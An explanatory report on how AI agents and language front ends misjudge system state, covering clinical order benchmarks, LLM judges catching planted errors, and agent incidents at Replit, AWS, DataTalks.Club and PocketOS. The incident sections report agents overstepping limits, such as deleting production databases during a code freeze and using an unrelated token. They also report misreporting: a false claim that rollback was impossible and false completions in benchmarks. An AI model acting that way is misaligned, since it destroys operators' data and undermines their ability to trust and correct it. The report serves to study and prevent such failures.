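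Far more often, the control did what its builders intended and the user misjudged what it covered. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed, and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. But the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one specific tool, and in Auto Mode the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without receiving the rules. One edit corrupted a document by inserting an invisible character. The user noticed days later, after the damaged file had reached the backups.

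The folder rules resemble a cockpit mode quite closely. Whether they applied depended on how the agent had opened the file, which the user neither chose nor saw. Fixing a bug would have solved the Gemini case, but the loading mechanism for the folder rules had no bug in that sense, and the user needed to know what it covered.

Invisible settings can also block actions that the user wants. In Codex Desktop, some users chose full access and turned off approval requests, but the agent still refused to delete files when they told it to. A hidden policy for each task overrode the setting on the screen. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", and with approval requests off, the users had no way to approve the deletion.

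### Written instructions and enforced rules

Users in Yan's episodes based their expectations on documentation, settings, their own instructions and the agent's past behaviour. These sources differ greatly in strength. A written instruction, unlike a rule the software enforces, works only if the model receives it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Yan found that people nevertheless treated all four sources as a single boundary and almost never said which parts the software would enforce.

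A chat window encourages this, because "never delete anything without showing me first" looks like a setting once the agent has agreed to it. The user who lost thousands of notes had typed a similar request without punctuation. A commenter pointed out that the agent could have misread it, so ambiguity may have contributed as much as a failure to follow the request. An enforced rule that blocked every deletion until the user had seen a list would have worked however the agent read the request.

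Taukoor and colleagues' translator proposed fewer hazardous actions when its prompt told it to refuse them. An operator can therefore reasonably use written instructions to reduce risk, but shouldn't count on them to prevent a particular action. A rule counts as enforced only if the software checks it at the moment of action, and the Gemini case shows that a list of loaded rules doesn't prove that it does.

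### When people noticed, and what they could do

No report described the user noticing a problem before the action began. Nine users noticed during the action, and five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects. The other 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. This fits the cockpit research, which found that crews tend to discover a mode problem from what the aircraft does.

However, the zero may partly reflect how Yan selected episodes. Yan included only those with a consequential action or change in the agent's control state, so a user who spotted the wrong setting and corrected it in time would probably not appear. The study therefore can't show how often people catch these problems early.

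Noticing the problem didn't always help. Users who tried to intervene contained it fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in eight. In the rest, the user didn't try or the report didn't include this information. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether that would also wipe out unsaved work.

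Some users could no longer tell what state their work was in. After resuming a task in Codex Desktop, several saw the conversation at an earlier point and risked redoing later work that was still saved on disk. A maintainer identified the fix, which prevented new cases but didn't repair histories already stuck. In another episode, an old checkpoint reappeared with a "Continue" button, and the user refused to press it for fear of repeating actions that had already taken effect.

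Yan's counts can't be read as failure rates, because Yan chose the episodes for their detailed reports. Yan also coded them alone, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and planned to recode some as a check but never did. The 30 episodes come from 24 faults, so some are repeat accounts of the same problem, and the last batch of reports still included new kinds of problem. The evidence for one of the three failed controls, the task that ran 116 times, comes from the user's own logs. The study is good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, especially where someone else reproduced them. It doesn't show which product is safest, and applying it to plants or hospitals means assuming that their operators would be misled in similar ways.

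### Can the operator just ask?

Pilots in Woods and Sarter's research kept asking of their automation, "What is it doing now?" A language front end might improve mode awareness because operators can ask it that question and get an answer, which pilots couldn't do with the autopilots of the 1990s. An operator could ask which database is connected, what the current permissions allow, or what a request for a slower motor would do, without finding and decoding an indicator.

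Some evidence supports this. In a study by Figliè and colleagues, managers completed the easiest task faster with a chatbot than with a dashboard, though they were asking about a factory, not the chatbot's own settings. Asking questions could also help operators learn the system during quiet periods. The pilots had trouble predicting what their automation would do, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that crews needed more chances to explore how it worked.

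But people ask only when they suspect something is wrong or know that they don't know something. One of Sarter and Woods's pilots said after the simulated flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Even when asked directly about the autothrottles, only three of the 16 pilots who had omitted them recognised the omission, and an operator working alone has no researcher to ask. At Strasbourg, the captain reacted to the high speed without questioning the descent that had caused it.

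The answer also has to be true. The Gemini user checked, and the listing showed the deny rules as active. The user whose permissions disappeared in demo mode had a diagnostic tool that reported no problem. Neither answer came from a language model, but a model that consulted the same listing or diagnostic would have repeated the mistake. Asking the agent to delete an unneeded branch would have been a better test of the deny rules than checking whether they were on.

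Asking also takes time. Woods and Sarter found that the extra work of dealing with automation tends to come when people are busiest. A server administrator planning tomorrow's maintenance has time for a few questions, but an operator with a machine moving the wrong way should press the stop button.

People also miss changes on permanent displays, so none of this proves that such a display would do better. In the Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites, pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, although a green box highlighted each one. Rosenkrans also reports a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers changed the autopilot's vertical mode without a crew command. The cockpit indicated every change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

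*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends displays that are always present for complex and uncertain work, and displays that appear only under certain conditions for simpler work. The advice is based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, not on a comparison with chat. A chat answer is closer to the second kind of display because it appears only after someone asks. It can also go out of date while still on the screen. If the front end correctly reports at 9:00 that it is connected to the test database, then switches to the live one at 9:20, the old answer still reads "test".

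## What happens when a clinician's words become orders?

In a hospital, the open patient record works like a mode. "Start 40 milligrams of Lasix a day" doesn't name a patient, so the order goes to whichever patient's record the clinician has open. With a language front end, a speech recogniser turns the words into a transcript, a model extracts a structured order from it, and a tool call writes the order to the record. Each step can add an error that the next step processes as if it were correct.

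### What order entry fixed, and what it added

Hospitals made a similar change when they replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerised order entry, in which a clinician selects the drug, dose and schedule on a screen. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* credits these systems with removing illegible handwriting, guiding prescribers and providing an audit trail. It treats the overall fall in errors as uncontroversial, but notes that new kinds of error appeared and that severe errors became more common in some hospitals.

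Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, studied new kinds of medication error at one teaching hospital. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, ran interviews and focus groups, and watched staff use the order entry system. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely. For example, some staff mistook the pharmacy's stock display for a dosing guideline, so a doctor who saw 10-milligram tablets in stock might conclude that 10 milligrams was the usual dose. The system also split a patient's medications across several screens, and its rigid forms sometimes led to wrong orders.

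American Medical News (2005) reported that critics quickly objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and the hospital no longer used it. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, also cautioned that one hospital and one product might not represent the industry. Those are good reasons not to expect the same 22 problems elsewhere. But a new interface can add errors that nobody is looking for even when it reduces the total. Koppel and colleagues never claimed that order entry made things worse overall, and they cited studies in which it cut medication errors by up to 81 percent.

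### From speech to transcript

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) tested the first step, transcription. Google's NotebookLM transcribed recordings of 12 practice consultations between medical students and people trained to play a patient. The researchers compared each result with a transcript that one physician had typed by hand and another had checked.

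The consultations averaged 14 minutes and 2,226 words. NotebookLM got 3.3 percent of the words wrong, mostly by leaving them out. About 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning, and eight of those involved medical terms. The mistranscribed words included the drug names atorvastatin and lisinopril, and giving the model the expected terms in advance made no difference. A missing word can matter as much as a wrong one, since dropping "don't" from "don't restart the lisinopril" would give the next step the opposite instruction.

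NotebookLM also assigned about 48 words per consultation to the wrong speaker. This kind of error could make a patient's report of taking "two tablets a day" look like a doctor's order.

Better sound made the transcripts much more accurate. When the researchers had people re-enact six of the consultations close to a microphone, without talking over each other, word errors fell from 71 to 23 per consultation, and errors that changed the meaning fell from 19 to 10. Accuracy also depended on the product, with word error rates of 4 percent for NotebookLM and 18.5 percent for Otter.ai in a pilot on two consultations.

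All 12 consultations used the same clinical scenario. NotebookLM was running on a model from 2025, so current error rates may well be lower, but rates in a noisy ward could be higher.

### From transcript to structured order

*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by researchers at Microsoft, in which teams built software to extract orders from transcripts of consultations. Each order has four fields. One of them, provenance, lists the turns in the dialogue that support the order. In the paper's example, a doctor decides to put a patient with heart failure on Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid.

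| Field | Entry for the Lasix order | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "lasix 40 milligrams a day" | Words shared with the reference | 66.8% (GPT-4) |
| Order type | Medication | Correct category | 81.5% (GPT-4) |
| Reason | Shortness of breath, acute heart failure | Words shared with the reference | 41.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Provenance | Turns 126 and 127 | Turn numbers shared with the reference | 63.0% (GPT-4) |

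The test had 100 consultations containing 255 orders, and six teams entered the final ranking. Before scoring the fields, the software paired each extracted order with one in the reference answers. The best system scored 81.8 percent on this pairing. The pairing score penalises both missed and invented orders, and it limits how high the other scores can be.

The scores for descriptions are of little use for judging safety, because a description can share most of its words with the correct one and still give the wrong dose. "Lasix 400 milligrams a day" shares four of its five words with the correct description, so it would score 80 percent despite the tenfold overdose, and a harmless rewording could score lower.

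The reference answers also leave things out. In the same example, the doctor wants a blood sugar test in about a month, but the reference description gives only the name of the test, so a system that reproduced it perfectly would lose the timing. The doctor also tells the patient to continue taking omeprazole, a drug for reflux. Under the competition's rules this isn't a new order, because the patient already has a prescription and the doctor didn't explicitly renew it. A model that extracts it could create a duplicate order.

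Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, describe errors made by their system, which used Llama 4 and came fifth. One doctor wanted a white blood cell count in two to three weeks. The model once reduced this to general blood work with no date, and once turned the date into a follow-up visit. In another consultation, it invented an email follow-up in one month. It also cited only one of the two conversation turns that supported a cholesterol test, and 10.8 percent of its orders in the final test cited no turns.

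Correct turn numbers would let a clinician compare an order with the words that led to it without rereading a transcript of about 100 turns. But the numbers refer to the transcript, not the recording. If the speech recogniser transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, the order can cite the right turn and still be for the wrong drug.

These models are old, and some of the failures came from the instructions. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 1 percent on provenance, while the winning team's GPT-4 system, with detailed rules and a fixed output format, scored 63 percent. Newer models would probably score higher on every field, though Corbeil and colleagues note that the reasons for orders are hard to extract, partly because doctors scatter them through the conversation.

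### From structured order to health record

Most large health record systems support FHIR, a standard way for software to read and write patient data. A GET request reads data, such as a potassium result, and a POST request creates a record, such as a prescription. Two benchmarks test whether models can use these requests, and they give very different impressions.

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by clinicians, most of which involve a single step such as finding a lab result or placing one order. The first models tested scored between 4 and 69.67 percent, according to *Medmarks* (2026), which also reports that GPT-4.1 later reached 91 percent, or 98 percent with an added memory. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) reported 94.0 percent for the medical model of the same name, 93.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Cura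 1T's lead over Claude is about one task. Its developers used benchmark scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, although they excluded the test questions from the training data.

Before that training, the underlying model often identified the right clinical action but produced an order the system rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. This failure is relatively safe because software can report the rejection and a clinician can enter the order by hand.

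*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks, which take 27 tool calls on average. The tasks are adapted from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and each patient's record is loaded into a working FHIR server. In one sample task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The model has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent lab results, decide whether the dose is adequate, refer the patient to cardiology and write a plan. Six checkpoints cover these steps, and the referral checkpoint passes only if the referral exists in the record. A task succeeds only if every checkpoint passes.

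In May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3 percent of tasks, the most of 12 models, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 with 29.3 percent and GPT-5.4 with 27.7 percent. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7 percent. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts for only 28 percent of tasks.

| Model | MedAgentBench (July 2026) | PhysicianBench (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
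| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

Of these models, the one with the highest MedAgentBench score did worst on PhysicianBench. A model's ability to place a single order on request is evidently a poor predictor of whether it can complete a whole case.

Much of that difference comes from clinical judgement rather than from turning words into orders. Reasoning errors accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints on PhysicianBench, and missing or incorrect orders for about 19 percent. In the most common order failure, the model wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. A colleague who read the note would reasonably think the order had been placed.

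Newer models still have this trouble. *InclusionMed* (2026) reran PhysicianBench in November with 22 models and analysed the failures of the ten that ranked highest across its five benchmarks, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Together, the ten failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, or about 14 percent. Carrying out actions had the highest failure rate of any category, at a median of 17.4 percent.

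A model that fails at 14 percent of checkpoints would complete a task with seven checkpoints about 36 percent of the time if failures were independent, and more often if they cluster on hard cases.

The models also seldom check their work. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) scored eight models on PhysicianBench tasks for whether they confirmed the necessary conditions before acting and verified afterwards that the action had taken effect. Scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored highest, but its 0.46 for checking was well below its 0.87 for carrying out the required actions. Some of these scores depend on automated evaluators, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between acting and checking is large.

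### Eight kinds of planted error

Hospitals and researchers can use a second language model, called a judge, to review what the first one did. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested such judges by planting errors in correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks. A run is the full sequence of the model's requests to the record, the responses it received and its final answer.

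Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 by language models and 56 written by script. Each had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type. Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately. The main measure was

*Δ* = *P*(flag | faulty run) − *P*(flag | correct run),

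where *P* is the share of runs that a judge flags as unsafe. A judge that flags everything catches every error but has a *Δ* of 0, because it flags the correct runs just as often.

Three of the error types show how differently a run can go wrong.

In a wrong-patient error, a request carries another patient's record number. Suppose a clinician asks the model to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if the level is low. If the model uses the wrong record number, it retrieves a real result that belongs to someone else. The resulting order may be wrong for the patient who receives the drug, even if it is correct for that result.

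In a dose error, the order has the right patient, drug and format, but the potassium or magnesium dose is ten times too high or too low. For example, 2 grams of magnesium might become 20. Under Ghafouri's rules, a tenfold overdose is in the highest category of potential harm, which includes permanent injury and death.

In a false completion, the model's final answer reports an action that never happened. For example, the clinician reads that a referral has been ordered, but the run contains no request that creates one. The clinician then has no reason to order it. False completions were also the most common action error on PhysicianBench, so they aren't merely an artifact of this test.

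The table shows how many of the planted errors each method caught when the judges could see the whole run.

| Planted error | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
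| Required lab check deleted | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| False completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

### What the judges needed to see

Judges given only the task and the final answer could not tell correct runs from runs with errors that left the answer unchanged. Their *Δ* was −0.01, and they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. As with the light curtain, a better judge could not have helped, because the task and final answer were the same in both kinds of run.

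Judges did better when they saw the model's requests, and seeing the record's replies as well raised *Δ* by a further 0.39. With everything in view, *Δ* reached 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6 percent. Adding the model's own reasoning to the requests and replies brought no overall benefit and made judges worse at spotting misreported values. Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all.

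The benchmark's grader had a different flaw, which was that it graded only the order and not how the model had arrived at it. It therefore passed all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted a required lab check. A high MedAgentBench score doesn't prove that a model checked the patient's potassium before prescribing more. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test in which models audit patient records, similarly concluded that a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model reached it properly. It also found that every system gave definite verdicts on cases where it should have deferred.

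The effect on real scores seems small. Of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, the rule-based checker flagged only nine, or 1.5 percent. In all nine, the model was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the result that justified the decision. Two models produced those runs, and others may skip checks more often.

The checker and a majority of the judges together caught 97 percent of the planted errors. The judges caught every wrong code, all of which the checker missed. Neither needed the benchmark's reference answers, which the grader relies on but a hospital wouldn't have for a live order.

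Every error that got past both was a misreported value, such as a potassium level that differs from the one in the record. These errors are dangerous because a clinician may act on the number without opening the record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the value was wrong.

The 97 percent figure doesn't show how the combination would perform on a ward. Ghafouri used the checker to select the correct runs, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Real errors would be much rarer than planted ones. If one run in 100 contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be genuine. The test server also acknowledged new orders without saving them, no clinician reviewed the harm ratings, and nearly all of the correct medication runs came from scripts rather than models.

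### What incident reports can miss

These language model results all come from simulated consultations or test records, so they can't show how often such errors reach patients. Hospitals usually learn that from incident reports, which have been a poor guide to the causes of errors even with ordinary order entry.

Amato, Salazar and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, analysed 2,522 reports of medication errors made at the ordering stage. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*, the reports came from six sites and 51.9 percent involved order entry. A hospital that places most of its orders by computer will also make most of its ordering mistakes there, so this figure doesn't mean that order entry caused half of the errors. Amato and colleagues could assign a cause in only 403 of the order entry cases,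 or 31 percent, partly because the reports varied in format and quality. AHRQ PSNet (2018) notes that an earlier study blamed some safety problems on a failure to track and learn from users' concerns.

A language front end would make some causes of ordering problems harder to recognise. One of the most frequent problems in Amato and colleagues' reports was an order that never arrived where it should have. A nurse waiting for a drug could mistake a false completion for this problem and might report a routing fault. If the speech recogniser mishears a drug's name and the doctor signs the order, whoever reports the error may write that the doctor chose the wrong drug. Unless the form has a field for whether a model drafted the order, nobody may think to look for the recording.

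Clinicians may also correct a bad draft without reporting it, since no harm has occurred. Ratings inside the software are unlikely to capture these errors, because users of the Saint-Luc assistant rarely rated its answers. A hospital with few reports could therefore have a safe system or one whose errors go unrecognised. Staff could find out which by comparing recordings of randomly sampled consultations with the orders in the patient record, and checking for spoken orders that are missing from it.

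## What went wrong when agents acted on live databases and servers?

A company usually finds out within hours that its database is gone, whereas a wrong drug order can stay in a patient's record unnoticed. Some owners have published full accounts of such losses, including the command that did the damage. Three of these accounts, and a disputed press report about Amazon, show what can happen when coding agents have write access to production systems.

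Five causes recur in these cases. The agent can misread the request. The agent or the operator can be wrong about the system's state. The agent can have more authority than the operator knows. The operator can rely on a written instruction as if software enforced it. The action may also be impossible to undo.

### A code freeze on Replit

Replit is a website where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He documented the experiment in social media posts (Fortune, 2025). On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which according to SaaStr held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

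Lemkin had announced a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes an instruction that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The instructions were clear, but on Replit the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. In most software teams, the server enforces a freeze by rejecting changes. SaaStr later concluded that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

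Lemkin was also mistaken about the system's state. The preview version of the app, where the agent tried things out, shared a database with the live app, so every command the agent ran during development could reach real records. SaaStr had assumed the preview had its own database. SaaStr says the agent ran the destructive commands after some queries came back empty. That detail probably comes from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of why a model did something.

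The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr got its data back, but Lemkin had nearly accepted the loss because the agent that caused it was also the one telling him it was permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by giving apps separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent can talk but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode was a real freeze. The separate databases matter more, because the same deletion would then have destroyed only test data, no matter how the agent handled the warnings.

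### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The second case has no first-hand account from the engineers involved. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost one customer system for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

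Engineers often repair a broken test environment by deleting and recreating it, but this is a poor way to repair a service that customers are using. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not asked a second person to approve the changes, though they normally would have.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account uses), which it called "user error" and "not AI". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action.

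The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's report includes Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The disagreement is about a second incident. GeekWire reported that Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and that a spokesperson then said it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

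Nobody has published the engineers' request, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro misread it. Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but it hasn't made clear whether the engineer approved this deletion, approved a whole class of actions in advance or was never asked. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that approval by a second person had been customary but not enforced. There are no reports of lost data.

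### Two state files at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering, lost its production systems on 26 February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, published a timeline of the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Of the four accounts, it shows most clearly how a reasonable request turned into the wrong command.

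Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it has built and is responsible for. The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists. The command is exact, but its text doesn't name what it will delete.

That evening Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS using Claude Code. The agent recommended a separate setup for the new site. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month and put the site under the same Terraform configuration as the course platform.

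The trouble developed in five steps.

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no state file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began building new copies.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those.
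3. While the agent was deleting duplicates one by one, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner. Grigorev saw the message, thought it logical and let the command run.

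The database, the network and the servers were gone by about 11 p.m. Fortune (2026) traced the disaster to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that was only part of the cause. The missing state file only produced duplicates. Restoring the correct file made the deletion possible, because `terraform destroy`, which would have removed the duplicates before, would now remove the course platform. In the notation for exact control, *a* = *f*(*c*, *s*), the agent changed the state *s* while the command *c* and the function *f* stayed the same.

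Grigorev expected to restore from nightly snapshots, but the command had deleted them too. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which adds about 10 percent to his bill, and an engineer there found a snapshot that Grigorev's own console didn't show. AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

"This incident was my fault", Grigorev wrote, explaining that he had delegated commands he should have reviewed and relied on backups he had never fully tested. He is not new to Terraform, which is part of the curriculum he teaches, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He no longer lets the agent run any Terraform commands, and an automatic job restores the latest backup every night to check that it works.

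### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, lost its production database on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the deletion happened one day after an announcement by Railway, the company hosting the database.

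The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login failed because the credentials didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

To do that it needed a credential for Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway commands. It found a token, a long password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The agent used it to send a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. This was the production volume, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

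The text of the command didn't show the danger, just as a request to start a machine doesn't show that somebody is reaching into it. An identifier looks the same whether it belongs to a test volume or a company's only live database. Railway's software could have looked up which it was, but it checked only that the token was valid and didn't ask for confirmation.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest scope. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's screens didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave the broadest one.

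Railway's detailed list of tokens is more convincing than Crane's denial that narrower ones existed. A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. But Crane has a point about limiting tokens to particular operations. Crane wanted this token only for changing web addresses, and Abdelwahab lists none limited to that, apart from the permissions that users grant to third-party apps.

Nobody disputes that the API lacked a safeguard. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway knew the API had no delay. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

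The backups appeared to be gone too. Railway kept a volume's backups within the volume, and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume deleted them. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at the counters of rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

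Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, which Crane didn't know about and couldn't reach. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the company could not tell Crane whether the backups would help. On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. The damage was therefore a weekend of disruption rather than the permanent loss Crane had feared in a widely shared post.

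### Five causes in four cases

| Cause | Replit and SaaStr | AWS Cost Explorer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | No, the freeze was clear | Unknown, since the request isn't public | Partly: "delete the duplicates" became "delete everything listed" | No, nobody asked for a deletion |
| Wrong picture of system state | Yes, preview and live app shared a database | Unknown | Yes, the old state file was loaded | Probably, since the task concerned staging |
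| Authority wider than the operator knew | Yes, development commands reached live data | Yes, by Amazon's account | Partly: Grigorev knew the agent could run the command, but not that it would delete the snapshots | Yes, a token for web addresses could delete volumes |
| Instruction mistaken for an enforced rule | Yes, the freeze | Possibly, approval by a second person | No | Yes, safety rules in the prompt |
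| No way back | No, though the agent reported none | No sign of lasting loss | Only through AWS support | Only through Railway |

None of the four incidents was a plain translation error like a dropped minus sign. The DataTalks.Club incident comes closest, since Grigorev wanted something deleted and the agent, in trying to delete it, replaced a slow, selective method with a command that deleted too much.

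At SaaStr and PocketOS, the agent went beyond the request. Lemkin had forbidden changes, and Crane's agent was supposed to fix a login problem in a test environment. A model that translated every instruction perfectly could still have done the same damage, because neither operator had asked for a deletion. If the newspaper's sources are right, the AWS case probably belongs with these two, since the engineers seem to have specified a problem and left the method to Kiro. Nobody outside Amazon can be sure without seeing the engineers' request.

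Accuracy scores for translating requests are a limited guide to how well agents perform. Hofmann and colleagues could check each result against a specific instruction, but an agent that works for an hour on "fix the login problem" chooses dozens of actions not specified in the request, and the operator may not learn of a harmful one until it has run.

PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor's system prompt prohibited the model from running destructive commands without an explicit request. (The rule the agent later quoted was about Git, a program for tracking versions of code, so it didn't strictly cover a database volume.) Crane had relied on these rules, much as the users in Yan's episodes had relied on theirs, and concluded afterwards that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Crane and Grigorev also each had something called a backup, but one command could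 delete it together with the original.

### The model, the credentials or the interface?

People who have studied these cases disagree about what to blame. Crane puts the agent first in the post's title and stresses that PocketOS was using a leading model with explicit safety rules, as vendors advise. The agent also searched for a credential outside its task, which a careful employee probably wouldn't have done without asking. A token with too much power can stay in a file for years without causing harm until something uses it.

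Others blame the systems that accepted the command. Will Madden of Prisma, which makes database software, argued in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that these are "tool failures", because people should be able to delegate database work and expect the tools to make it safe. Customers on Railway's forum were similarly divided. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user named sungkhum asked whether Railway would change its design. One reply called the scope of Railway's tokens dangerous, and another said customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

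Most of these sources have something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway wants agents to use its platform, Prisma sells tools it says would prevent such accidents, and Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Grigorev had the least to gain from his conclusion, since he blamed himself. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement about PocketOS from Cursor or Anthropic.

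One strong argument for blaming credentials and interfaces is that a narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have prevented most of the harm at PocketOS, even if the same model had made the same mistake. These safeguards would also have protected the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April. Improving the model would have helped only the people who use it, and would have made the mistake less likely but still possible.

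Such accidents are more likely with an agent than with a script, which Amazon does not address when it argues that the same thing could happen with any tool. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API had always run any authenticated command immediately, and that automated scripts relied on this. A script for updating web addresses sends the same few commands every time, so it will never delete a database, even if its token allows it. An agent can compose any command that the token permits. Replacing the script with an agent therefore makes an old, tolerable weakness much more dangerous, even though the token and the API stay the same.

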